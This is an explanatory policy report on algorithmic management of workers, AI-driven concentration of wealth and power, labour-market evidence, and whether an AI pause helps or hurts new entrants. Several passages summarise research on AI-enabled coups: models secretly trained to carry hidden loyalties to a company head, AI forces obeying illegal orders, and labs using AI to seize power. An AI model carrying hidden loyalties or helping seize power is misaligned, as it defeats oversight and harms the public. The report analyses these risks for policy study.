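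It is also unclear how many people the directive will protect. The Commission's usual figure is 43 million platform workers. But in representative surveys, platform work makes up 2 to 5 percent of EU employment, according to Eurofound's *Online platform work in the European Union*. That would be 4 to 10 million of the about 200 million people in work. In AIM-WORK, 2.7 percent of respondents had received any income from a platform in the past year, and only about a fifth of those had platform work as their main job.

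The directive doesn't cover an Amazon packer in Poland, because she doesn't work through a platform. Her protection comes from EU laws on data protection, employee consultation, and health and safety, and from the AI Act, which classifies some AI systems for managing workers as high-risk. The Act doesn't apply to a simple timer, since it isn't AI.

### California's attempts

California began with a 2021 law on warehouses, Assembly Bill 701. It requires large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas in writing, and forbids quotas that prevent them from taking breaks or using the toilet. In 2024 the state's labour commissioner fined Amazon almost $6 million for failing to provide those notices at two warehouses. Amazon replied that it has no fixed quotas. It compares workers with what their team achieves, so the dispute was partly about whether a target that changes with the team's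 performance counts as a quota.

In 2025 the legislature passed a much broader measure, Senate Bill 7, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have covered employers in general, required them to give notice of automated systems used in decisions about workers, and stopped them from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. In his veto message, he accepted that such systems can harm workers, but objected that the bill required notices even from businesses using harmless tools and did too little about specific misuse.

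Newsom also pointed to new regulations from the state's privacy agency. As adopted in 2025, they give employers until January 2027 to start notifying workers when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions such as hiring, pay and dismissal. An employer can avoid these rules by having a person with real authority review the software's recommendations. This review may improve some decisions, but a worker whose boss nearly always agrees with the software would get no notice.

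### The case for and against the rules

Newsom's complaint is also the employers' most persuasive one. A rule that covers everything the OECD counts would apply to 79 percent of firms in the European countries it surveyed, including some that do no more than record hours digitally. All of them would have to write notices and keep records, which would be hardest for small firms. A narrower rule on automatic dismissal or cancelled shifts would affect far fewer firms.

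Employers can also argue that software treats people more consistently than a supervisor with favourites, and that human review could bring the favouritism back. Some employers monitor workers because other laws require it, which Eurofound notes can be the case in finance and transport. Platforms also offer work to people who struggle to find it elsewhere. Among respondents to Eurofound's online survey who worked only through platforms, 32 percent were homemakers, 20 percent students and 16 percent unemployed. If employee status makes each worker more expensive, platforms may take on fewer workers and require fixed shifts.

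Supporters of the rules reply that the mistakes are too common and harmful to leave to the companies. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared, which would mean roughly one in seven respondents lost access to work over something they hadn't done. Human Rights Watch campaigns for these rules, and the figures rely on workers' own accounts of their cases, but even a much lower rate would be a good reason to have a person check before an account is closed.

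Software can also penalise workers for using their rights. A court in Bologna ruled in 2020 that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. A program that scores reliability without accounting for the reasons for absences will penalise strikers even if nobody intended it to.

An employer might cite the neutral results from Western Europe as evidence that the software does little harm and new rules are unnecessary, while a union might credit the rules already in place there. The surveys can't show which is right, because they don't include data on the same workplaces with and without the rules.

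No study has yet measured what the directive does to workers' pay, hours or discretion, and the AIM-WORK and Eurofound surveys took place before the deadline. The evidence on works councils comes from case studies and comparisons between countries, which can't rule out other differences as the cause. Four countries met the directive's deadline, so researchers could compare platform workers there with those in countries that act later. But repeating AIM-WORK would give them too small a sample. It aimed for 2,500 interviews in a country like Estonia, and if 2.7 percent of those were with platform workers, that would be about 68 people, enough to detect only a very large change.

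## Arguments and data on whether AI concentrates wealth and power across society

A German works council can delay monitoring software because the law gives it a say. It also helps that the company needs the workers the council represents. If AI could do their jobs, the council would keep its legal rights, but the company would have much less to lose by upsetting its staff. Several recent works apply this reasoning to whole countries, arguing that ordinary people have a share of wealth and political power largely because owners and governments need their labour.

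### The loss-of-leverage argument

1. Owners need workers to make and sell things, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. People can quit, strike, disobey orders or resist taxes, so owners and governments have to offer them something, such as wages, schools or the vote.
3. AI, with robots for physical work, becomes able to do most of these jobs more cheaply.
4. Withholding labour then does little damage, so people can't demand as much.
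5. Income and decisions go to whoever controls the AI, along with the chips, energy and land it needs.

History gives some support to the idea that governments concede more to people they need. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, cite Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for taxes and military service. It is still a prediction that AI will replace most workers, and to do so it would have to take over physical work too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. It adds that matching people at every task would require significant technical progress in robotics.

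Employers can gain leverage before they replace anyone. In Cullen and colleagues' model, the threat of a substitute is enough to lower pay. But partial automation can strengthen workers. If AI does nine of the ten steps in a job and only people can do the tenth, those people can still stop all the work by striking. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the early tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones. Rising pay in the next few years therefore wouldn't refute the argument, which makes it hard to test in advance.

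### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without anyone seizing it. They think societies serve people partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and boycotts, but mostly because the economy and the state need human work. A company that lets AI make its decisions may beat one that waits for human approval, and governments face the same pressure from rival countries. Companies that get rich this way can then lobby for laws that make it easier to replace people.

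In the paper's milder outcome, people are richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Owners might lose power too, because they may delegate so much that the AI systems end up in control. The paper therefore supports the claim that most people would lose power better than it supports the claim that a small group would gain it.

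*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume technology keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. That is a big assumption, because people who lose their incomes stop buying things, and they may vote or riot to slow the technology down.

### Governments that live on oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). A government funded by oil has little financial reason to educate its people, because their work doesn't pay for the state. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken this incentive more than oil does, since oil eventually runs out and oil states still need people to run the army and the ministries. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's and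 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

However, oil states treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and one autocrat ruled each country from the 1970s onwards. Between the early 1970s and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, think rulers pay for welfare when they fear a revolt. Norway, already a stable democracy when it found oil, put its oil money into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per person.

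These cases suggest that a windfall harms people mainly when they can't threaten their rulers or vote them out. Drago and Laine worry that AI would weaken both protections. Surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless, and few countries are as well governed as Norway. But they also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. That is encouraging for established democracies if AI money affects politics the way oil money does.

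### Soldiers who never refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research group Forethought, argues that AI could remove this need. A head of state could have AI-controlled forces built to obey him even when his orders are illegal. The head of an AI company could have its models secretly build loyalty to him into later models, some of which would eventually run military equipment. Or a few executives and officials could keep the best models to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and planning. Strikes against the new rulers might then achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' jobs.

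All of this would require AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote in April 2025. But it wouldn't require most people to lose their jobs first, because an automated army might be enough. Employment figures are therefore a poor warning of this danger.

Forethought recommends training models to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties and buying military AI from several suppliers. It also wants AI developers to share their most powerful systems with several independent groups. These measures could spread control over AI without changing anyone's income. Forethought admits that a leader bent on seizing power might remove some of them.

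### When information costs nothing to copy

People can also withhold information. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, start from the old problem that a news report or a scientific result is expensive to produce but almost free to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Copyright, secrecy and the effort others needed to use published information have helped producers get paid, but AI reduces that effort.

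Once anyone can analyse all public information, the people with the money to act on it profit most. If a public paper describes a promising drug, for example, a company that can pay for trials will gain more from it than a student with the same AI. Vincent and colleagues describe an extreme outcome, a "capital singularity", in which investors keep pooling their money because larger pools make better use of information, until a few actors, or even one, control most of the money. They acknowledge that evidence on whether big investors beat small ones has been mixed. They predict that big investors will clearly do better with AI, but they don't measure this.

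Vincent and colleagues propose collective bargaining by journalists, researchers, artists and others who produce information. Trusted organisations would hold the members' data and negotiate payment and conditions with AI companies, and governments would confirm that this doesn't break antitrust law. Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation would be enough on its own, because AI companies have political influence and countries struggle to coordinate. They also doubt that open models would be enough, because people still need capital to profit from them.

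In Cullen and colleagues' model, workers also do better by bargaining as a group. But bargaining can't recover information that companies have already used for training. Licence fees could be easier for large AI developers to pay than for small ones, which might concentrate the industry further.

### Who decides who gets an income

AI can shift money from workers to employers, as when software reduces a packer's wage premium and her employer keeps the difference as profit. If AI replaces her and she lives on a monthly payment, the government or company that pays her decides whether she has an income at all. Both cases involve redistribution, but someone could support taxing profits to reverse the first and still fear the power that the second gives to whoever controls the payments.

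Suppose the packer used to earn $40,000 and now receives $40,000 from the state. Her income is the same, but she has lost some bargaining power. Her employer risked losing her work if it cut her wages, but the government would save money by cutting her payment and lose no work. Kulveit and colleagues warn that relying on the state to correct the economy makes people depend more on the state continuing to act in their interest, at the same time as the state needs their taxes less.

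A company would be an even less reliable source of income, because the people it pays can't vote out its managers. Drago and Laine point out that OpenAI originally planned to distribute profits above some limit to the world, but by 2025 it was changing its structure to remove limits on what it could keep.

An official has more power over a recipient if he can stop her payments individually than if the law requires equal payments to everyone. Pensioners already live largely on government transfers, and democratic governments hesitate to cut pensions because pensioners vote. But most younger adults in these societies work and pay taxes, so pensioners' security doesn't prove that a whole population could live securely on transfers.

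Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, would rather keep people in work than give everyone equal cash payments. *First look* (Axios, 2026) reports his argument that such payments don't account for the purpose and social connection people get from work and could crowd out better policies. He would use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in areas such as care, education and public services. "Tighter job markets give workers options," he wrote in an essay quoted in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026).

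Such jobs would also depend on government money. But if the work is needed, the workers keep some leverage, because a strike by carers does harm that a protest by people living on grants might not.

### Young workers and missing jobs

If AI is already reducing the need for workers, employment in the jobs it can do should be falling. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tested this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent.

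Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employment rose 6 percent in the whole sample and about 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so there is no sign of AI eliminating jobs across the economy.

The 19 percent gap also doesn't measure how many people are out of work. A graduate who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer widens the gap even though she has a job, because she lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the other. Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the sample fell only about 2 percent, though it grew in every older group.

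Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology companies or account for rising interest rates and remote work, and the losses are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT's release. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in their sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations and leaves out companies that opened or closed during the period.

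Other researchers have found similar drops in hiring in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. Those drops began in 2022, which is early for ChatGPT to have caused them. McKinsey Quarterly reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute much of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work, which makes novices harder to train.

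The Banque de France found in *Generative AI* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. This resembles the American pattern, but this finding can't separate the effect of AI from other influences on the same occupations. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a broader cause. According to Head Topics in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, which doesn't rule out a smaller effect in particular jobs.

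The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that US white-collar employment would now be about 33.4 million if it had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, but it is 31.9 million. Irwin and Brown report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say AI may not explain the whole gap of 1.5 million, because interest rates rose and companies had hired heavily during the pandemic.

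The size of this gap depends heavily on the trend. If white-collar growth had slowed by just 0.3 percentage points a year after 2019 for some other reason, such as an ageing population, the gap would be about 0.8 million. The count shows that white-collar work is no longer growing as it used to, but it doesn't identify the cause.

None of these studies measures leverage directly. Experienced workers could even gain bargaining power for a while if employers stop training their replacements.

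### Pay and the labour share

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers were adjusting through hiring rather than base pay. Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo Global Management. By contrast, they estimated that real wage growth had declined by 6.7 percent in the jobs that use AI most, with no detectable change in employment. Low earners lost the most, and there was no significant effect on top earners.

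The two studies use different measures of exposure and pay, and the Stanford team separates young workers from older ones, so both could be partly right. Edlich and Slok conclude that firms are capturing the gains from AI, but slower wage growth alone doesn't show who received them. Customers could have received them through lower prices, or there may have been no gains if demand for these jobs fell for other reasons.

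If firms across the economy were keeping more of what workers produce, the labour share should fall. Kulveit and colleagues describe the US share as stable at around 60 percent for over a century. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure for businesses outside farming fell from more than 60 percent in 2000 to about 54 percent in late 2025. The measures differ partly in how they treat the income of self-employed people. Most of the fall happened before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't have caused that part.

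Any effect of AI so far would be hard to see in these figures. Edlich and Slok put the lost pay at $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 for each of 5.8 million workers. The US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so even if all that money became profit, the labour share would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points, which is less than ordinary changes in the business cycle.

Total pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If output doubles while labour's share drops from 60 to 40 percent, total pay rises by a third, but owners' income triples, from 40 to 120 for every 100 the economy used to produce. This is close to the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which people are better off but have less influence.

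### Competition, cheap models and votes

Companies don't necessarily keep what AI saves them. If AI cuts the cost of preparing a tax return from $100 to $10, a firm without rivals might charge $95, while firms that compete hard might charge little more than $10. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) argues that the result depends on competition, ownership, taxes and workers' bargaining power. Lower prices can also create jobs by increasing sales. Marciniak cites a study in which cheaper robots raised employment in Japan because companies expanded production. In the United States, employment and pay fell in areas with more robots. In Germany, local employment held up overall, partly because services absorbed workers and fewer young people entered manufacturing.

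Industrial robots do a narrow range of tasks, so displaced workers could move into other work. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that workers will still have this option if AI can do the other work too. Competition between AI suppliers would still make products cheap, but that would be little help to someone with no income. This competition would also push employers to replace people faster, since any company that refused would have higher costs than its rivals.

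Cheap models might instead help more people do skilled work. AEI's *The End of Work* argues that AI can let nurses handle more diagnosis and paralegals draft complex filings, which would expand the middle of the labour market. The study of customer support agents partly supports this, because novices improved much more than experts. But a tool that helps novices can also let experienced workers do without them. The payroll data fit both possibilities, since employment is flat or rising where AI mostly complements people and falling among young workers where it mostly automates tasks.

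A cheap model could also help a worker leave a bad employer and start a business, as Goldfarb suggested for small sellers. That preserves the worker's leverage only as long as customers can't get the same service directly from the AI.

People who lose their power as workers can still respond by voting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called in April 2026 for a national wealth fund and taxes on robots, according to CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*. In The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), Representative Greg Casar proposes a mass employment programme paid for by taxes on AI. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) calls financial support necessary but not sufficient, and says society should keep looking for ways to maintain full employment. AI companies have an interest in appearing to offer solutions, but their support could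 still make such taxes easier to pass.

Drago and Laine object that a country that taxes AI to pay its citizens could fall behind one that doesn't. Countries already tax companies and fund pensions while competing with each other, so competition constrains such taxes but doesn't prove they must fail. The harder problem is whether elections will still constrain a government that no longer needs most voters' work, taxes or military service. Norway's experience is encouraging, but Norwegians still staff its army, courts and ministries. No democracy has yet had to operate without depending on its citizens in these ways. Voters have more leverage to secure legal claims to AI income while the government still depends on them, though the case for acting is harder to make while most of them still have jobs.

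## Theories of how a pause affects new entrants

If AI moves income and power towards the companies that control it, the number of those companies matters. A pause could raise or lower that number, depending mostly on whom it stops.

### A leader at 100 and a follower at 80

Suppose AI capability is measured in points. The leading laboratory has 100, and a follower has 80 and gains 25 a year. A rule that caps every model at 100 for a year would stop the leader and let the follower catch up in 9.6 months. If every laboratory instead had to stop where it was, the follower would still be 20 points behind at the end of the year. With no pause, the leader might use its own AI to speed up its research and gain 50 points a year. After a year, it would have 150 points and the follower would have 105, widening the gap to 45.

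People who disagree about whether a pause protects incumbents may therefore have different rules in mind. The leader loses its lead under a cap and keeps it under a freeze, but in this example even a freeze leaves the follower closer to the leader than continued racing would.

The follower may not be able to keep gaining 25 points a year, because some of them come from learning what the leader has already worked out. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this for two rival countries, though the arithmetic works for companies too. Learning is fast while the gap is wide and slows down as it closes. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

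T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

G is the gap, a is what the follower gains each year from its own research, and δ is the yearly rate at which it closes the gap by learning. Suppose that 5 of the follower's 25 points come from its own research and 20 from learning. Then δ is 1, and catching up takes ln 5, or 1.6 years (about 19 months), which is twice the first estimate. The follower is still 4 points behind when a one-year cap ends.

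| Rule | Gap after a year if the follower always gains 25 | Gap after a year if it mostly learns from the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Cap at 100 | 0 | 4 |
| Everyone stops | 20 | 20 |
| Leader slows to 10 a year | 5 | 11 |
| No pause, leader speeds up to 50 a year | 45 | 36 |

A follower that can learn from the leader benefits less from a cap, but it is also harmed less by a race, because a larger lead leaves it more to learn. If the leader kept advancing at 50 points a year, the gap would level off at 45 points. If it slowed to 10 points a year, the gap would level off at 5, and the follower would never pass it. The leader can slow down and stay ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone. With Gan's illustrative numbers, that pace takes less than 1 percent of the leader's computing power, compared with 50 percent at full speed.

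A freeze also changes more than the 20 points suggest, because companies can keep buying chips while it lasts. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch a stopped leader if it broke the rule at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it broke it two years later. If a rule let followers restart before leaders, the followers could therefore close the gap quickly.

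### What a cap leaves alone

A follower that reaches 100 has a model as good as the leader's, but it doesn't have the leader's customers. The leader sells the better product for most of the year and can spend the revenue on chips. *Capital and industry*, an essay on the economics of AI development, estimates that the largest sites serving a single AI company are heading towards a cost of about $200 billion. It argues that such costs already lock out almost all potential entrants, even without a pause. If a small company invented a better method, the incumbents could scale it up before the inventor could build enough computing power to compete.

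Chips also affect how fast a follower can catch up under a cap. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Buying that much computing power is harder if the companies that own the data centres are also partners of the leading laboratories. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* warns that such ties could cut rivals off from cloud computing or proprietary data.

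The leader may also have secret training methods and unreleased models. Suppose its public model has 100 points but an internal one has 115. If the cap applies only to public models, the follower can match the public model and still be 15 points behind when the cap ends. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that hidden models also make it harder for two companies to keep to a slower pace voluntarily. The longer a company can develop in private, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

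A follower that overtakes the leader during a pause may not stay ahead. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader stops for 36 months while the follower keeps working and passes it. Yet 3.6 months after restarting, the leader becomes the first to build AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's pace. A cap does little for competition if the entrant can only copy, though a stronger follower than Gan assumes might keep its lead.

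### Making rivals pay more

Suppose instead that the rule is a licence, and every developer has to pay $50 million for the tests and paperwork. That is 0.5 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 500 percent for one that takes in $10 million, so the leader might welcome the licence.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained why a dominant company might prefer raising its competitors' costs to undercutting their prices. Selling below cost loses money now in the hope of a monopoly later. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rivals stay in the market. The strategy works if it raises the price the dominant company can charge by more than it raises its own average cost. Suppose a testing rule adds $1 to the leader's cost of serving a customer and $5 to a small rival's, and prices rise by $3. The leader then makes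 $2 more per customer and the rival makes $2 less.

That depends on customers having no alternative. If they can switch to a free open-weight model that the rule doesn't cover, the leader can't raise its price and has only added $1 to its own costs.

A rule can help the leader even when it costs every company the same. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, showed this for costs that don't depend on how much a company sells. Suppose two companies each earn $40 million a year, and either would earn $120 million alone. If each has to pay $50 million a year for a licence, both lose money. Once one leaves, the other makes $70 million, which is more than it made before the licence existed. To be the survivor, a company has to convince its rival that it will stay, but it doesn't have to be the better company. Pushing for an expensive rule is a fairly convincing sign that it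 will stay.

A flat licence fee is most likely to reduce competition if it applies to developers well below the frontier. A $50 million fee would be a serious obstacle for a university spin-off adapting an existing model, but it would hardly matter to a company trying to reach the frontier, which needs billions of dollars of computing power anyway.

### Why an industry might want rules

Stigler (1971) argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries usually get the regulation they want and that it mainly benefits them. The American oil industry, for example, had obtained quotas on imported oil. The quotas cost buyers about $5 billion a year, although a $2.5 billion subsidy would have been worth as much to the industry. But refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every newcomer who opened a refinery. Stigler proposed that any industry with enough political power will try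 to control entry. He noted that the US aviation regulator had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, although he never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Applied to AI, his theory predicts that incumbents will favour a freeze or an expensive licence and oppose a cap that only they have reached.

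Such rules often have sincere supporters too. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), gave the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support them on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they sell more liquor when the bars are shut. Politicians can then serve the bootleggers while justifying the laws with the Baptists' moral reasons. In the AI version, researchers who fear a catastrophe are the Baptists and a company that wants fewer rivals is the bootlegger. The theory doesn't imply that the researchers are wrong about the danger.

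Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, also noticed that regulators like simple rules that apply to everyone, because these are easier to enforce and leave less room for mistakes. A flat cap and a flat licence fee are both rules of this kind, but they have opposite effects on followers.

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that the first companies in a market are also the first to gain political influence, and can lobby for standards that suit their own technology. New entrants then copy the incumbents' approach and compete using it, because regulation might rule out a different one. Callander's remedies include making a dedicated agency responsible for regulating AI early on, and separating the parts of the industry with the most money from those with the most jobs.

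Callander describes regulation as a race in which policymakers have to learn what rules AI needs before the industry becomes powerful enough to refuse them. A pause might help by giving policymakers more time. But he assumes that they learn mostly by watching people use the technology, and a pause would slow that learning while incumbents went on earning money and hiring lobbyists.

Stigler's theory does not easily explain how regulation starts. A 2021 assessment on ProMarket, a publication about competition and politics, points out that industries have opposed too many new rules for all of them to be secret favours. A second, more sympathetic ProMarket article also says he "overclaims". Stigler himself acknowledged that small companies tend to have more influence in politics than in the market. For example, under the original oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent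 of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8 percent. Legislators who exempt small AI developers would follow the same pattern.

Protection can also wear off. Yandle's example was the telephone company AT&T, whose monopoly weakened once microwave and satellite links could bypass its wires. A licence for large training runs would similarly protect incumbents less if someone found a way to train frontier models with far fewer chips.

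### What happens to followers in a race

These theories address the effects of a rule, but racing without one might also concentrate the industry, through recursive self-improvement. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the belief that progress would then depend only on how good the best AI systems are at AI research, so any company could turn a small lead into one that nobody can close. The Institute for New Economic Thinking raises a similar possibility. A race without a pause might therefore end with one or two winners, which would be worse for entrants than a freeze.

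The capability gap between a leader and a follower can grow even if the follower stays the same amount of time behind. Suppose each company's AI raises its capability by half every year. In two years, the leader goes from 100 to 225 and the follower from 80 to 180, so the gap grows from 20 to 45, but the follower is about six and a half months behind throughout. To get beyond the follower's reach, the leader has to grow faster than the follower, or six months has to become enough time to do something decisive, such as take over a market or disable a rival's computers.

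Followers might also get to use the leader's AI. Whitfill imagines OpenAI training GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A rival could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without paying for the earlier steps. Commenters on the forum post suggested that OpenAI could keep its best models for internal use or limit how much outsiders can run them, and that a thief might steal the model. The argument that racing entrenches leaders is more convincing if the leaders keep their best systems to themselves. If they publish what they learn, the opposite could happen. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), laboratories that immediately share every capability finding all work from the same frontier.

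Winning the race might not secure the winner's position either. *The main impact from automated AI production* expects automated research to concentrate influence over a frontier company, but suggests that the people who first hold that influence might lose it.

A leader worried about all this could slow down on its own, but *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that it might lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Fudenberg and Koh worked out when two profit-seeking companies would slow down anyway, because a disaster would end both companies' profits. In their "pacing strategy", the leader stops while the follower races to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety research does. This kind of voluntary slowdown leaves the companies tied, so it erases the leader's advantage rather than entrenching it.

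The leader keeps racing, however, if the risk of disaster is low or safety research is too far behind. Slowing down can also earn the leader less than racing if it expects its rival to race whatever happens. In one example, it earns about 1.5 percent less. The model includes only two companies, so it doesn't show how a tie between them would affect a third that wants to enter.

A pause may only postpone a runaway lead, because a leader that still has more chips when the pause ends can start to pull away then. Entrants therefore benefit most if the pause lets them catch up, or if governments use the time to give them access to computing power or to the leaders' research.

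### A jump at the end

Some objections apply even to a pause that treats entrants well. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a post from the 2023 debate, argued that chips would keep improving while training was paused. When the pause ended, companies could use several years of hardware improvements at once, and AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to test it properly. The post assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, which would make it 16 times higher after ten years.

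After one year it would be only 1.3 times higher, so a short pause would produce a small jump from better chips alone. But companies also keep buying more chips. If their total computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, it would quadruple in a year. The richest companies would presumably buy the most, so a jump could help incumbents more than entrants.

Governments could reduce the jump by raising the limit in steps, or by restricting chips as well as training. The post argued that governments would probably handle the end of a pause badly, and that even a gradual end would leave developers with better hardware than they would otherwise have had at that stage. One reader objected that supporters of a pause see it as a stopgap until countries agree on lasting international rules, so it needn't end with everyone racing again.

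If AI speeds up AI research, a race could also produce a sudden jump in capabilities, with less safety work done beforehand. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by both countries cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent even though computing power keeps growing, because safety research continues. These numbers are illustrative and sensitive to what happens after one country builds expert-level AI. A 24-month pause cuts the chance to 7 percent if that country can make the other's programme safe, but only to 79 percent if the other carries on.

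### A pause that never ends

Another contributor to the 2023 debate estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of open-ended restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Germany's three-month halt to some nuclear power in 2011 became part of a permanent exit. An AI pause might also become permanent because nobody knows how to prove that a model is safe, especially if people fear that it hides its intentions.

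A permanent freeze would be the worst outcome for a follower, which would stay at 80. The leader would do worse under a permanent cap, because anyone with enough money could eventually reach 100 and sell the same product.

Legislators could set an expiry date, so that extending the pause would require a new vote. Some moratoriums end quickly, as scientists' 1974 halt to certain genetic experiments did. A long pause would be hard to maintain. As computing power grows, a country that cheats can reach the frontier sooner, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In Gan's main example, an agreement stops being worth keeping after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. The contributor who feared a permanent pause agreed that one lasting decades would probably need a global police state. Without one, a pause seems more likely to collapse than to last forever.

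### Who does the enforcing

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group that studies internet policy, thinks a global pause would fail because countries don't trust each other and nobody could force a large one to comply. A working pause, the group says, would require "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide. The officials who checked for illegal training could also learn a lot about how companies and citizens use their computers. A government that decides who may train AI models could favour companies that help its army or spy agencies, and an entrant without those connections might wait longer for permission.

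The group sees early signs of this in the United States. An executive order in June 2026 set up a classified process for deciding which models count as frontier. It also set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days to examine those models before their release to other partners. The group compares this with the decades when American officials treated encryption as a weapon and tried to keep strong versions from civilians.

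Supporters of a pause can answer that inspectors would count chips in large data centres and wouldn't need to watch everyone's laptop. Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. *Who Can Say No?* notes that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Inspectors also don't have to catch every secret project. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of detecting one in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, although a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

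Leaving the companies alone could also concentrate power. Forethought's report on coups and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* both warn that leading laboratories could use their own AI to seize power. A government strong enough to stop them might abuse its position, which is a reason to give courts and independent inspectors a say in who may train AI models.

Surveillance would probably have to grow as training methods improve, because inspectors who start with the leaders' data centres would later have to visit the entrants' smaller ones too.

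## What the pause proposals say and whom they would bind

A cap on AI capability would let followers catch up, while a freeze would keep them behind. Most of the best-known proposals from 2026 include neither. Some would provide the means to slow AI development later, and others would limit its speed. An agreement that companies signed at the White House in September does not include a slowdown.

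### Early calls for a cap

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and a government moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. More than 1,000 experts signed, but the letter had little effect, according to Arizona State University's *Responsible innovation and AI acceleration* (2025).

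OpenAI had just released GPT-4, so the letter's cap was roughly at the leader's level. In the example with a leader at 100 points and a follower at 80, the follower would reach 92.5 in six months if it always gained 25 points a year, or about 90 if it mostly learned from the leader. But the letter didn't define "powerful". A cap on capability would have stopped OpenAI from building something better than GPT-4, but a cap on computation would have let it do so by improving its methods.

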